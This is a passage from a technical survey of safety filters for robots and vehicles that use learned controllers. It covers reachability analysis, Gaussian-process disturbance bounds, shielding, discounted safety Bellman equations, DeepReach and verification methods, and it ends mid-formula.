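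The last test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed spills, and labelled the failures by hand. They trained a controller to handle the bag badly by having it imitate people who lifted a secretly sealed bag by its closed end. Without the filter, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 grasps. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and three of those spills were of a single sweet. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the network recognised the new bags as similar objects but predicted their movement wrongly.

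### Constraints given in words

A filter trained to prevent spills does not keep a robot away from a wine bottle on the table. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train one filter that receives the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle", together with the camera images. In one simulated task, a robot arm must move a block while avoiding one or two named objects. In another, it must wipe dirt off a table under the same kind of constraint. The ordinary controllers for these tasks do not take the constraint into account.

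| Filter, using camera images | Collisions, moving a block | Collisions, wiping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 84% |
| One filter per object | 56% | 58% |
| One filter for all sentences | 46% | 72% |

These rates come from 50 scenes per task. The gains came with a large drop in performance. With the shared filter, the robot placed the block in 40% of scenes instead of all of them, and wiped 6% of the dirt instead of 62%.

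To check that the filter was following the sentence, Tabbara and colleagues steered the arm towards an object named in the sentence and then towards an unnamed one. In the block task, the arm touched the named object 26% of the time and the unnamed one 74%. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the arm touched the named object 52% of the time and the unnamed one 60%, so the filter barely distinguished between them.

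The sentence specifies which failure this filter should avoid, but the margin function in training was still the distance to the named object, as measured by the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues had tested whether vision-language models could supply the failure labels instead. They showed 11 models 250 images with a failure and 250 without. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 75.8% of the images correctly but detected only 56.4% of the failures. Two models labeled every image safe. Another detected 85.6% of the failures but also labeled 64% of the safe images as failures. The test was demanding because any disturbance of a named object counted as a failure, and images from a single moment may not show that an object has moved.

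The same team also addressed the dependence on the robot. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train one filter for several two-armed robots and give it a description of each robot's links and how they are moving. They tested it on five simulated tasks with an added obstacle in the way, again using a geometric distance as the margin function. Without a filter, the robots hit the obstacle in 64.1% of runs. With the filter, the rate was 39.8% for robots included in training and 49.8% for robots left out. When the Piper robot was left out of training, however, the filter raised its collision rate from 51.6% to 56%. Describing the robot to the network therefore helps with transfer on average but not reliably.

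### Guarantees when the model is learned too

In a latent safety filter, even if V is computed exactly, a value of at least 0 means only that the robot has actions whose average predicted outcome the classifier does not label a failure. This supports a claim about actual sweets on a table only if the latent state preserves every detail that matters for a spill, the classifier is right at the boundary of failure, and the world model is right about every action the filter might choose. The network must also approximate V well. Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation has no formal assurance and that it is an open question how errors in one component affect the others.

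The world model is least reliable in situations missing from its data, and many failures are missing because people avoid recording them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a simulated car driving into a forbidden region that never occurred in training. The world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so the filter does not detect the danger.

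Their remedy is to count unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree, which gives a number u. The margin function becomes

l̃ = min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

with a positive scale factor κ, so it is negative if the classifier reports a failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε. Reachability analysis then finds actions that avoid both. Tien and colleagues had subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar states from a learned reward without success. A minimum works differently from a sum, because a good score from the classifier cannot make up for a high u.

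Seo and colleagues measure disagreement in a way that tries to separate ignorance from noise. If all the networks predict the same wide spread of outcomes, the situation is noisy but familiar. If each predicts something different, the data did not cover it. They compared several filters on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 starts each:

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded |
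|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Labelled failures only | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Labelled failures and unfamiliar situations | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| The same, without separating out noise | 18% | 28% | 54% |

The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold ε. On a simulated car whose training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states, but raising ε by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. Seo and colleagues set ε by *conformal prediction*, which uses recordings held back from training. They choose ε so that nearly all of these recordings stay below it nearly all the time. A new recording from the same source will then do the same with a probability chosen in advance.

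That guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often the filter misses an unfamiliar one. Seo and colleagues also warn that a prediction can be wrong even in a situation that counts as familiar. For example, networks trained only on dry and wet roads might all mistake ice for water and predict the same stopping distance. Then u would be low and the car would brake too late.

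## Reachability-based safety filters around a learning controller

The latent safety filters for robot arms learned from recordings what counts as a failure and how a scene responds to an action. In an older design, engineers supply both, as a written margin function and equations of motion. They compute the safety value function V in advance, let the learning algorithm choose any action where V is positive, and impose the safe action everywhere else. With u_L(x) for the learner's action in state x and u*(x) for the safe one, the controller is

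u = u_L(x) if V(x) > 0
u = u*(x) otherwise

Engineers call such a filter *least restrictive* because it overrides the learner only where safety requires it. Suppose the car's brakes can slow it by between 4 and 5 m/s each second, so that V is d − v²/8. At 20 m/s, the filter lets the learner act freely until the wall is 50 metres away, then brakes fully. The guarantee does not depend on the learner's reward or training method, so it holds even if the learner's network is untrained or changes during the drive.

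The guarantee assumes that the filter checks V continuously. If it checks ten times a second, a learner that accelerates at 2 m/s² from 20 m/s can lower V by about 3 metres between checks, so the filter has to intervene while V is still at least about 3 metres.

Fisac and colleagues replace an unsafe action with the safe action that raises V fastest, because this helps if the model is slightly wrong. They could instead have used the nearest permitted action, as filters based on control barrier functions do.

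### Estimating the disturbance from measurements

A wide bound on the disturbance w shrinks the safe set, but w may exceed a narrow one. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimate the bound from data, treating w as an unknown but fixed function of the state. For example, a short downhill stretch 30 metres from the wall adds the same acceleration each time the car crosses it. The machine measures w by subtracting the model's predicted acceleration from the observed acceleration.

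A *Gaussian process* turns such scattered measurements into an estimate for every state. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite number of states follow a joint normal distribution. The engineer chooses how strongly the values at two states are correlated, usually less strongly the farther apart the states are. The method then gives each state a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and the bound is

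μ(x) − zσ(x) ≤ w(x) ≤ μ(x) + zσ(x)

where z is 1.96 for a probability of 95%. Suppose that before any measurement μ is 0 and σ is 0.5 m/s², so the bound is about ±1 m/s² everywhere. The car then measures a w of 0.6 m/s² in one state, with a typical measurement error of 0.1. In that state, the bound narrows to between 0.38 and 0.77. In a state whose correlation with it is 0.6, the bound runs from −0.45 to 1.14, so a measurement can also raise the worst case nearby. Far away, the bound is still about ±1.

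The 95% applies to each state separately. If the errors at 100 states along the edge of the safe set were independent, the bound would hold at all of them with only 0.6% probability. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, so the real probability is higher, but the bound can still fail somewhere on the edge much more than 5% of the time.

### Checking the bound during operation

Recomputing V with new data takes seconds or minutes, and in that time the machine may enter a region where the old bound is wrong. Fisac and colleagues prove that even then, the safe controller can keep V at or above some level α ≥ 0 indefinitely, as long as the bound holds in every state where V equals α. The state moves continuously, so it would have to pass through one of those states before V could fall below α.

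Suppose the ground slopes downhill more steeply than the bound allows in the last 5 metres before the wall. Wherever V is 10, the car is at least 10 metres from the wall, so a safe controller that takes over at that level stops the car before the slope. A controller that takes over only when V reaches 0 may let the car roll onto the slope, where the guarantee fails.

Fisac and colleagues derive two online checks from this result. The stronger one estimates the probability that the bound holds everywhere on at least one level set of V between 0 and its current value, and switches to the safe controller when that probability falls to a chosen threshold. The system then stays safe for all time with at least the threshold probability. But the calculation involves a joint probability over a whole surface of states, and the numerical methods available to them could handle only about 25 points at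 once.

Their experiments use a check that takes less computation. Let q(x) be the probability, given all measurements so far, that w(x) lies within the bound used to compute V. The learner keeps control only if V(x) is positive and q(x) is above a threshold. Just after a recomputation, q is 95% everywhere. It falls to 83% if new measurements shift the estimated mean by one standard deviation, and to 48% if they shift it by two.

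When the safe controller takes over, the probability that V does not fall at that moment is at least q. This local guarantee does not establish safety for the whole flight. It requires that the Gaussian process describes the disturbance well, that w changes at a limited rate between states, and that the controller has access to the exact state. The proofs also assume that the disturbance has the same effect whatever the action. This holds for a slope but not for ice, which affects the car mostly when it brakes. Fisac and colleagues say the results extend easily to such cases.

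### Learning to fly close to the ground

The framework was tested on quadrotors that learned to follow a changing target height indoors. The analysis covered only vertical motion, with altitude and vertical speed as the state variables. Failure meant hitting the floor or a ceiling 2.8 metres above it. A motion-capture system measured the state, and a separate controller kept the aircraft level.

In one experiment, the learner started in mid-air with all its weights at zero. It used a *policy-gradient* algorithm, which adjusts a controller's weights in the direction that appears to increase its return. The target alternated between 1.5 and 0.1 metres above the floor. The filter used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² on the disturbance and no online check.

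The untrained learner let the aircraft fall, but the filter applied full thrust near the floor, and the aircraft never crashed. Thrust lifted the aircraft back inside the safe set, the learner took over, and the filter soon had to intervene again. This cycle repeated for a while and slowed the learning, because the learner could not learn the effect of its own commands from measurements taken during an override. After about 40 seconds the learner climbed towards its target. By 60 seconds it was roughly following the target, and the filter intervened only during steep descents.

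Another flight shows why the online check matters when the bound comes from data. After ten seconds, the software fitted a first Gaussian process and computed a safe set that was too large. Measurements soon approached the edge of the new bound, and the check repeatedly kept the aircraft away from the ground. The software later computed a smaller safe set from 20 seconds of data, after which the check no longer had to intervene.

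The last experiment added an unmodelled disturbance. About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a floor fan that blew at the aircraft from the side. The aircraft used some of its thrust to stay level, which disturbed its vertical motion, most strongly near the ground. The initial bound of ±2 m/s² did not cover this disturbance. Without the online check, the aircraft hit the ground several times, even though the filter was still enforcing the computed safe set. With the check, the system detected the mismatch and kept the aircraft out of the airflow for the rest of the flight. These flights demonstrate the mechanism on a simple problem, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

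### Shields and theorem-proved monitors

Other methods, such as *shielding*, enforce a specification in the same way but compute the permitted actions with different mathematics. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shielding to reinforcement learning in 2018. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a shield comes from a simplified model with finitely many states, whereas a safety filter works on the original states, which are often continuous.

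A finite model combines easily with an automaton for a temporal logic requirement, but dividing continuous states into cells makes the shield more conservative. Suppose a shield for the car with 5 m/s² brakes groups all distances from 40 to 50 metres and speeds from 20 to 25 m/s into one cell. A car at 49 metres and 21 m/s could stop in 44.1 metres, but the shield has to treat it as unsafe because the same cell includes a car at 40 metres and 25 m/s, which needs 62.5 metres to stop.

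*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) starts from a proof, checked by the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that no sequence of permitted actions leads to failure. The machine is described as a program in which the controller repeatedly picks any action from a permitted set and the physical state then follows differential equations for some time. The proof can leave a quantity such as the maximum acceleration as a symbol and so cover every positive value at once, whereas a grid computation has to be rerun for each value.

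ModelPlex, the tool that Qian and Mitsch used to derive a reward, provides two monitors. The *controller monitor* tests whether the proof permits a proposed action. The *model monitor* tests whether the measured result of the last step agrees with the differential equations. If the car brakes fully for a tenth of a second from 20 m/s, an exact model predicts a speed of 19.5 m/s. If the measured speed is 19.6 m/s, the model monitor fails.

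While the model monitor succeeds, the learner chooses only among actions that the controller monitor permits. Fulton and Platzer prove that the original safety guarantee then holds during learning and for the finished controller. When the model monitor fails, the learner may take any action. They call this *justified speculative control* because the model that ruled out the other actions has proved inaccurate, which justifies trying them.

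When the data contradict the model, Fisac and colleagues' filter falls back on the action it considers safe, whereas Fulton and Platzer's justified speculative control lets the learner try other actions. On an icy road, the filter would brake, while justified speculative control would allow the car to accelerate. Braking is better here because ice weakens the brakes without reversing their effect. Speculation makes more sense when the model may be wrong in a way that makes the supposedly safe action harmful. Fulton and Platzer also reward the learner for returning to states that the model describes well, which reduced the number of unsafe states in preliminary experiments.

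### Safe sets computed directly from data

The Gaussian process in the quadrotor experiments corrected a model that engineers had already written. Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, do without that model. They use recordings of states, actions and rates of change, along with a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how much the rate of change under a given action can differ between two states. In the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, they replace the term max_u min_w ∇V · f with

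max_i min_r ∇V · r

where i runs over the recordings and r over the rates of change that recording i allows in the present state. Suppose a recording shows that full braking at 20 m/s takes 5 m/s off the speed each second, and this figure can change by at most 0.1 for each 1 m/s of speed. At 24 m/s, full braking then takes off at least 4.6 m/s each second. The method works out such a worst case for each recording and uses the best of them. The resulting V may be too low but is never too high, so the computed safe set lies inside the true one.

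Choi and colleagues tested this in a simulation of the XV-15, an aircraft whose rotors tilt forwards to change from hovering to cruising flight. Their first safe set was a small region where a backup controller keeps the aircraft safe. In each round, they flew short experiments near the edge of the current set and recomputed it with the new data. After 20 rounds and about 430 one-second flights, the set contained 51.6% of the true safe set by volume, and every flight had been safe. Each round took about 40 minutes on a graphics card, for a system with three state variables.

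The guarantee depends on the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to establish from finite data. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, replace it with a Gaussian process for the dynamics. Their probability covers the whole safe set at once, unlike the 95% for each separate state in the quadrotor experiments. They compared the methods on two simulated systems, each with two state variables and noise-free data:

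| Method | Share of safe set found, system drawn from a Gaussian process | Share found, polynomial system |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 51.3% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian process, guarantee at grid points | 68.3–78.8% | 57.0–92.4% |
| Gaussian process, guarantee for all states | 48.7–69.8% | not reported |

For the system drawn from a Gaussian process, the lower end of each range is for 99.9% confidence and the upper end for 50%. At 99.9%, the guarantee for all states gives a slightly smaller set than the Lipschitz constant does. The comparison favoured the older method because Oh, Kim and colleagues computed the Lipschitz constant from the true dynamics.

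On the polynomial system at 90% confidence, the range comes from the choice of correlation function. A function that allows rougher dynamics recovered only 57.0%. Every computed set lay inside the true safe set. The stated probabilities assume that the chosen Gaussian process describes the real dynamics, which the data alone do not prove.

### What a filter repairs in a wrong reward

If the filter is correct, the car never hits the wall, whatever penalty the reward gives for a crash. The designer therefore no longer has to choose that penalty, and the reward can simply measure progress. Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues checked favoured a crash over staying parked, but that would do no harm if a filter made the crash impossible.

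Oh et al. prove that filtering need not reduce the return that a learner can eventually reach. They define a *perfect* filter as one that leaves an action unchanged if it is certain to keep the system in the largest possible safe set, and otherwise replaces it with an action that is certain to do so. They train the learner with this filter as part of the environment. The filter makes every controller safe and leaves controllers that were already safe unchanged, so the best return with the filter equals the best return of any safe controller without it.

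They also ran two simulated driving tasks, in which a car had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting a wall or pillar. One of their filters simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and the trained controllers earned at least as much reward as those from two standard methods without a filter.

"Best" in this theorem means best under the reward as written, so the reward's other errors remain. A collision filter would not have kept the networks trained by Pan and colleagues from leaving cars stopped on the slip road, because a car can stand still without hitting anything. It also would not stop a robot from opening the wrong drawer, or protect a pedestrian whom the margin function l leaves out.

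A filter can cause harm if its constraint is wrong. The A320's lock-out worked like a filter at Warsaw when it blocked the crew's command for reverse thrust. A learning controller behind that lock-out could not have deployed the reversers any earlier, no matter how accurate its reward function was.

### Learners that press against the boundary

A bad reward can also make safety depend more heavily on the model. Suppose the car earns reward only for speed, and the filter's model sets the maximum braking deceleration at exactly 5 m/s². The learner drives at 20 m/s until the filter starts braking, 40 metres from the wall. If the brakes deliver only 4.9 m/s², the car hits the wall at 2.8 m/s. A driver who starts braking gently 110 metres away would stop safely with either set of brakes.

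Allowing for weaker brakes prevents this crash but can lead to frequent overrides. Suppose V allows for braking as weak as 4 m/s², the brakes actually deliver 5 m/s², and the learner always accelerates at 2 m/s². At the edge of the safe set, full braking raises V at v/4 metres per second, so the learner regains control. Its acceleration then lowers V at 1.5v metres per second, so the filter brakes again. If the filter reacts almost instantly, it is in control six-sevenths of the time. The car jerks between accelerating and full braking, and slows at 4 m/s² on average. A learner that braked steadily at 4 m/s² just inside the edge would arrive equally fast without any override.

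Control engineers call this rapid switching *chattering*. In earlier studies cited by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, controllers that ignored the filter kept proposing unsafe actions and triggering it. Choi and colleagues warn that their own filter may chatter in practice. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters switch in this all-or-nothing way, and researchers have paid relatively little attention to how a filter should intervene.

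Training behind the filter can help. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the learner trains with the same filter it will have in operation, so it learns from the consequences of overrides to avoid unnecessary ones. But this works only if overrides reduce its reward. In the braking example, the jerky car and the smooth one make the same progress, so a reward for progress alone would be the same for both. The designer would have to add a reward for comfort or a penalty for each override.

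The measured loss in task performance from filtering varies widely. There was no loss in the two driving tasks, where the learner trained with the filter in place, although the main results cover returns and violations, not how often the filter intervened. Tabbara and colleagues' filter for constraints given in words more than halved the share of scenes in which a robot placed its block. That filter was a learned approximation, and the robot's ordinary controller did not account for the constraint, so either could explain the loss.

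## Safety value functions learned by neural networks

A safety filter needs V in whatever state the machine is in, but engineers can compute V on a grid only for systems with up to about six state variables. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. Even a grid with two values for each of these would have 137 billion points.

A neural network takes a state and returns an estimate of V, so its memory use depends mainly on how many weights it has. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists methods tested on systems with up to 112 state variables. The 112-variable state was based on lidar readings.

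Engineers lose the guarantee when they replace a grid with a neural network. A grid's error shrinks as the grid becomes finer, but a network can be badly wrong in any state that its training covered poorly. Many of the methods in the survey also assume no disturbance, so even a perfect V would not cover the worst case.

### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Without a disturbance, the exact relation between the values of successive states is

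V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u V(x⁺) }

Reinforcement learning usually solves such an equation by repeated updates. The algorithm puts its current estimate of V into the right-hand side and uses the result as the new estimate. This can fail here because the equation also has wrong solutions. Suppose the car is parked 30 metres from the wall with its engine off, so its state never changes. The equation then becomes V = min{30, V}. The true value, 30, satisfies it, but so does −5, and a network whose estimate starts at −5 will stay there.

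Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, removed the wrong solutions with a discount factor:

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max_u V(x⁺) }

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues after each step. The run's smallest margin is l(x) if it ends now, and the lower of l(x) and the smallest margin that follows if it continues. The equation averages the two cases. For the parked car with γ = 0.99, the equation is V = 0.3 + 0.99 × min{30, V}, whose only solution is V = 30. An estimate of −5 rises to −4.65 after one update, and each further update removes another 1% of the remaining error.

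In general, suppose two estimates of V differ by at most D in any state. Their maxima over the actions then also differ by at most D, and taking the smaller of each maximum and l(x) cannot widen the gap. The equation multiplies the result by γ, so after one update the estimates differ by at most γD. This makes the update a *contraction*, so the equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting estimate.

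Learning a safety value function does not require a model of the dynamics. *Q-learning* estimates Q(x, u), the value of taking action u in state x, from recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a margin and the next state. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues checked its results against exact and numerical solutions, and used related methods to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of the equation with an opponent who chooses the disturbance.

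The convergence argument assumes that each update changes every state's value separately and exactly. A network's weights affect the values of many states at once, so correcting one state's value can introduce an error in another's.

### How discounting hides distant crashes

The discounted equation has a single solution, but that solution is not the exact V. Suppose l is 1 until an unavoidable crash n steps ahead, and −1 from then on. At the crash, V is −1. One step earlier it is (1 − γ) − γ, or 1 − 2γ, and n steps earlier it is

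V = 1 − 2γⁿ

With γ = 0.99, V is positive when the crash is 69 or more steps away and negative when it is closer. At ten steps a second, the equation therefore labels a car that is certain to crash in 6.9 seconds as safe.

The discounted V is never below the exact V, because ending a run early can hide a crash but never add one. Any error therefore makes a state look safer than it is. The error also depends on how the designer scales l, which does not affect the exact safe set. If l were −10 after the crash instead of −1, the label would be "safe" only at 239 or more steps before the crash.

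For the braking car, l is the distance to the wall, and a simulation can let the car pass through the wall so that l becomes negative. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the discounted V is already positive at 35 metres, even though a car braking fully from there still hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

A common remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training. This shrinks the error but slows convergence:

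| γ | Steps before a crash at which V turns positive | Distance labelled safe at 20 m/s | Updates needed to remove 99% of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 13.8 m | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 35.0 m | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 39.5 m | 4,603 |

Starting with a low γ gives the network a rough solution quickly, and the later stages only have to refine it. But γ must stay below 1 for the update to be a contraction, so some error always remains.

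### Discounts that preserve the sign

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the margin itself. They multiply the margin at each future moment by a factor that shrinks with time but stays positive, so a negative margin stays negative. They present the method for reaching a target and explain that it works in the same way for avoiding failure. In discrete time, the version for avoiding failure is

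V(x) = min{ l(x), γ max_u V(x⁺) }

The factor γ again makes the update a contraction. For the crash n steps ahead, V is now −γⁿ, which is negative for every n. At 69 steps it is about −0.5, whereas the earlier equation gave a value just above zero. In numerical experiments, El-Hajj and colleagues found that the boundary of the computed set matched the one from Hamilton–Jacobi analysis.

A network that approximates this V has to be very accurate near zero. A crash 500 steps ahead gives a value of only −0.0066 at γ = 0.99, so an error of 0.01 could make that state look safe. Over an unlimited horizon, every safe state has a value of 0, because the discounted margins shrink towards zero. An engineer therefore can't correct for an error of ε by keeping only the states with V of at least ε, since there are none.

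### Learning to reach a target safely

Reach-avoid tasks need a second function, r, which is at least 0 in the target set and negative outside it. To score a run, Hirsch and colleagues take the smaller of r at time t and the lowest margin up to t, then take the largest of these values over all t. The score is therefore at least 0 only if the system reaches the target before any failure.

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the discounted equation to this task. With the signs used here, it becomes

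V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ l(x), r(x) } + γ min{ l(x), max{ r(x), max_u V(x⁺) } }

Discounting now makes V conservative. A run that ends early has fewer chances to reach the target, so the discounted V is never above the undiscounted one. If an exact solution of the discounted equation gives V ≥ 0 at a state, the system can reach the target safely from that state.

A designer can use this by replacing "never hit the wall" with "slow to 1 m/s before the wall". However, the caution can be excessive. If r is 1 − v and the wall is a kilometre away, a car at 20 m/s can easily slow down in time, but with γ = 0.99 its V is −2.6. Raising γ reduces this error too.

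*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler score that keeps the right sign. A run scores βᵏ if it first reaches a base set safely after k steps, where β is the discount factor, and 0 if it never does. The average score is positive wherever the controller has some chance of success, though in a random system that chance may be small.

A neural network only approximately solves these equations, so none of them guarantees that a trained controller is safe. Hsu and colleagues treat the controller as an untrusted oracle and let a supervisor decide whether to follow it. For example, a supervisor could simulate the learned controller from the next state and allow an action only if the simulated run reaches the target without failing. This check relies on the simulator but not on the accuracy of V.

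### DeepReach

When engineers do have equations for the dynamics, they can train a network on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation directly. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, use a network that takes a state x and a time t and returns V(x, t). Training samples states and times at random and reduces the sum of two errors:

|V(x,T) − l(x)| at the final time T

λ |min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f, l(x) − V(x,t) }| at all sampled times

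Here λ sets the relative weight of the second error. Both errors are zero for the exact V, so training does not require correct values in advance. The first error is needed because a constant V that lies below l everywhere also satisfies the equation, and the first error rules it out.

Training begins at the final time, where the value function equals l, and gradually moves to earlier times. Information about the failure set therefore spreads backwards in time, as it does in a grid computation.

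The equation contains the slopes of V, so the network has to represent those accurately too. Most networks use *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The function computed by such a network is made of flat pieces, so its slopes change in jumps. The slope of the car's V with respect to speed instead changes steadily, as −v/5. Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions in place of ReLU units. On a test problem with two vehicles, networks with ReLU or other common units had an average squared error about ten times that of the sine networks.

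They trained a network with three layers of 512 units on each of four problems, using a single graphics card:

| Problem | State variables | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative positions | 3 | 16 hours |
| Two vehicles, separate positions | 6 | 17 hours |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 20 hours |
| Two cars passing a stranded car | 10 | 25 hours |

For the three-variable problem, the network's unsafe set differed from a grid solution in 0.43% of the volume. The network's error was about the same for the six-variable problem, which describes the same chase in more variables. This suggests that the difficulty depends more on the shape of the value function V than on the number of variables.

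Engineers can miss unsafe states when they split up a large system. In the nine-variable problem, a pursuer tries to make two other vehicles collide with it or with each other. Checking each pair of vehicles separately misses some positions from which the pursuer can force the other two to collide. DeepReach included these positions in its unsafe set, and simulated runs confirmed that one of them was unsafe.

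Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general. They also say that the network's inevitable errors make theoretical safety guarantees difficult.

### Corrections from sampled runs

Lin and Bansal developed their sampling correction for DeepReach. It raises the threshold for "safe" above the highest learned V among sampled states from which the controller failed.

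Simulating every state is impossible, so the result gives an upper bound ε on the share of states above the threshold that are unsafe, and a confidence that this bound holds. If more than a share ε were unsafe, the probability that N independently sampled states above a fixed threshold would all prove safe is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.001, 6,905 runs, all safe, give 99.9% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the states above the threshold are unsafe.

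This number of runs is the same for three state variables as for thirty, which is the method's main advantage. If each run lasts ten seconds and the simulator is 100 times faster than real time, the whole check takes less than 12 minutes. A larger system needs more computing time only because each simulated step takes longer or the network is harder to train.

Raising the threshold until no sampled failure remains can discard much of the safe set because of a few bad states. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) allows some failures in exchange for a weaker guarantee. Suppose an engineer samples 10,000 states above a fixed threshold. If none fail, she can be more than 99.99% confident that at most 1 in 1,000 states above the threshold is unsafe, but if five fail, the bound at the same confidence rises to 2 in 1,000.

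Both statements describe an average over states drawn from the same distribution as the samples, so the filter can still fail every time if the learner keeps entering the same small unsafe region of the set.

### Exact checks by mixed-integer programming

A worst-case guarantee has to exclude that corner too. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, obtain one by proving two conditions about a learned Q. With the signs used here, they are:

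1. Wherever Q(x, u) ≥ 0, the margin l(x) is at least 0.
2. Wherever Q(x, u) ≥ 0, some action u′ in the next state has Q(x⁺, u′) ≥ 0.

If the system starts with a state and action for which Q is at least 0, the second condition guarantees a next action that keeps Q at least 0, and the first rules out failure at each step. Q can satisfy both conditions without being close to the true value function. For example, it can be much too low in many states, although this makes the filter more restrictive. Errors from discounting are also acceptable if the finished network satisfies both conditions.

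To prove the conditions, Li and colleagues ask a solver to find a state and action that violate them. They describe each ReLU unit with a variable b that can only be 0 or 1. If the unit's input a lies between a negative bound L and a positive bound U, its output z satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ Ub, z ≤ a − L(1 − b)

These force z to equal a when b = 1 and 0 when b = 0, so the solver can treat the whole network as a set of constraints. This is *mixed-integer programming*, an optimisation method for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the solver proves that no violation exists, the guarantee covers every state and action in the model. If it finds a violation, Li and colleagues train the network further on that example and check again.

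The second condition requires only that a suitable action u′ exists, which is awkward to encode. The method therefore trains another network to propose u′ and proves that its proposals satisfy the condition. This can reject a valid Q if the proposals are poor, but it can't accept an invalid one.

A Q that is negative everywhere passes both conditions but permits no action, so the size of the verified safe set matters. Li and colleagues tested four small systems, including a robot arm and a wheeled vehicle, each with three to six state and action variables combined. An ordinary network's verified set had size zero on all four. Their design, which multiplies the outputs of two smaller networks, reached sizes of 0.47 to 0.69, apparently as shares of all state-action pairs.

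The solver's running time is the main obstacle to larger networks. Each unit whose input can be positive or negative doubles the number of on-off patterns. A good solver rules out most patterns in groups, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially. Li and colleagues' network has 128 hidden units, whereas each DeepReach network has more than 1,500. DeepReach's sine functions also do not fit this encoding, because a sine curve is not made of straight pieces. The solver needs equations for the dynamics as well, although the finished filter can run without them. The proof assumes no disturbance, so a gust of wind or a weak brake can invalidate it.

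### Learned value functions on a humanoid and a skidding car

Chen and colleagues tested how well the discounted equation works on their humanoid robot. They learned V for a fixed walking controller, so a state counted as unsafe if that controller would later fail. Failure meant losing balance or, in one task, being hit by a ball. They raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training and measured how many unsafe states the network labelled safe.

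They compared this with a new method that looks further ahead. For each recorded state, it draws a random number of steps, n, takes the lowest margin over those steps and, with probability δⁿ, also includes the network's estimate for the state that follows. In their main setting, n averages about 100 before they cap it to fit the recordings.

| Task | Unsafe states labelled safe, discounted equation | Unsafe states labelled safe, new method |
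|---|---|---|
| Balance on flat ground, simulation | 49.3% | 0.2% |
| Balance on rough ground, simulation | 59.7% | 6.5% |
| Avoiding balls, simulation | 60.5% | 6.1% |
| Balance on flat ground, real robot | 45.2% | 20.3% |
| Avoiding balls, real robot | 72.2% | 30.5% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of the discounted equation to slow learning, because each update passes information about a fall back by only one step. As evidence, they cite a version of their method that looks one step ahead, which they describe as having no discount and which did about as badly in simulation. But with their usual δ of 0.99, that version is mathematically identical to the discounted equation with γ = 0.99. The comparison therefore shows that looking further ahead helps, but it cannot distinguish the effect of slow learning from the error caused by discounting. On the real robot, even the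 better method missed between a fifth and a third of the unsafe states, which is far too many for a filter that has to prevent every fall.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, apply the discounted equation to a car that has to swerve round an obstacle on a slippery road. A swerve that misses the obstacle may still send the car into a spin, so they combine a collision margin a with a stability margin b. With the signs used here, the combined margin is

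l = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κa) + e^(−κb))

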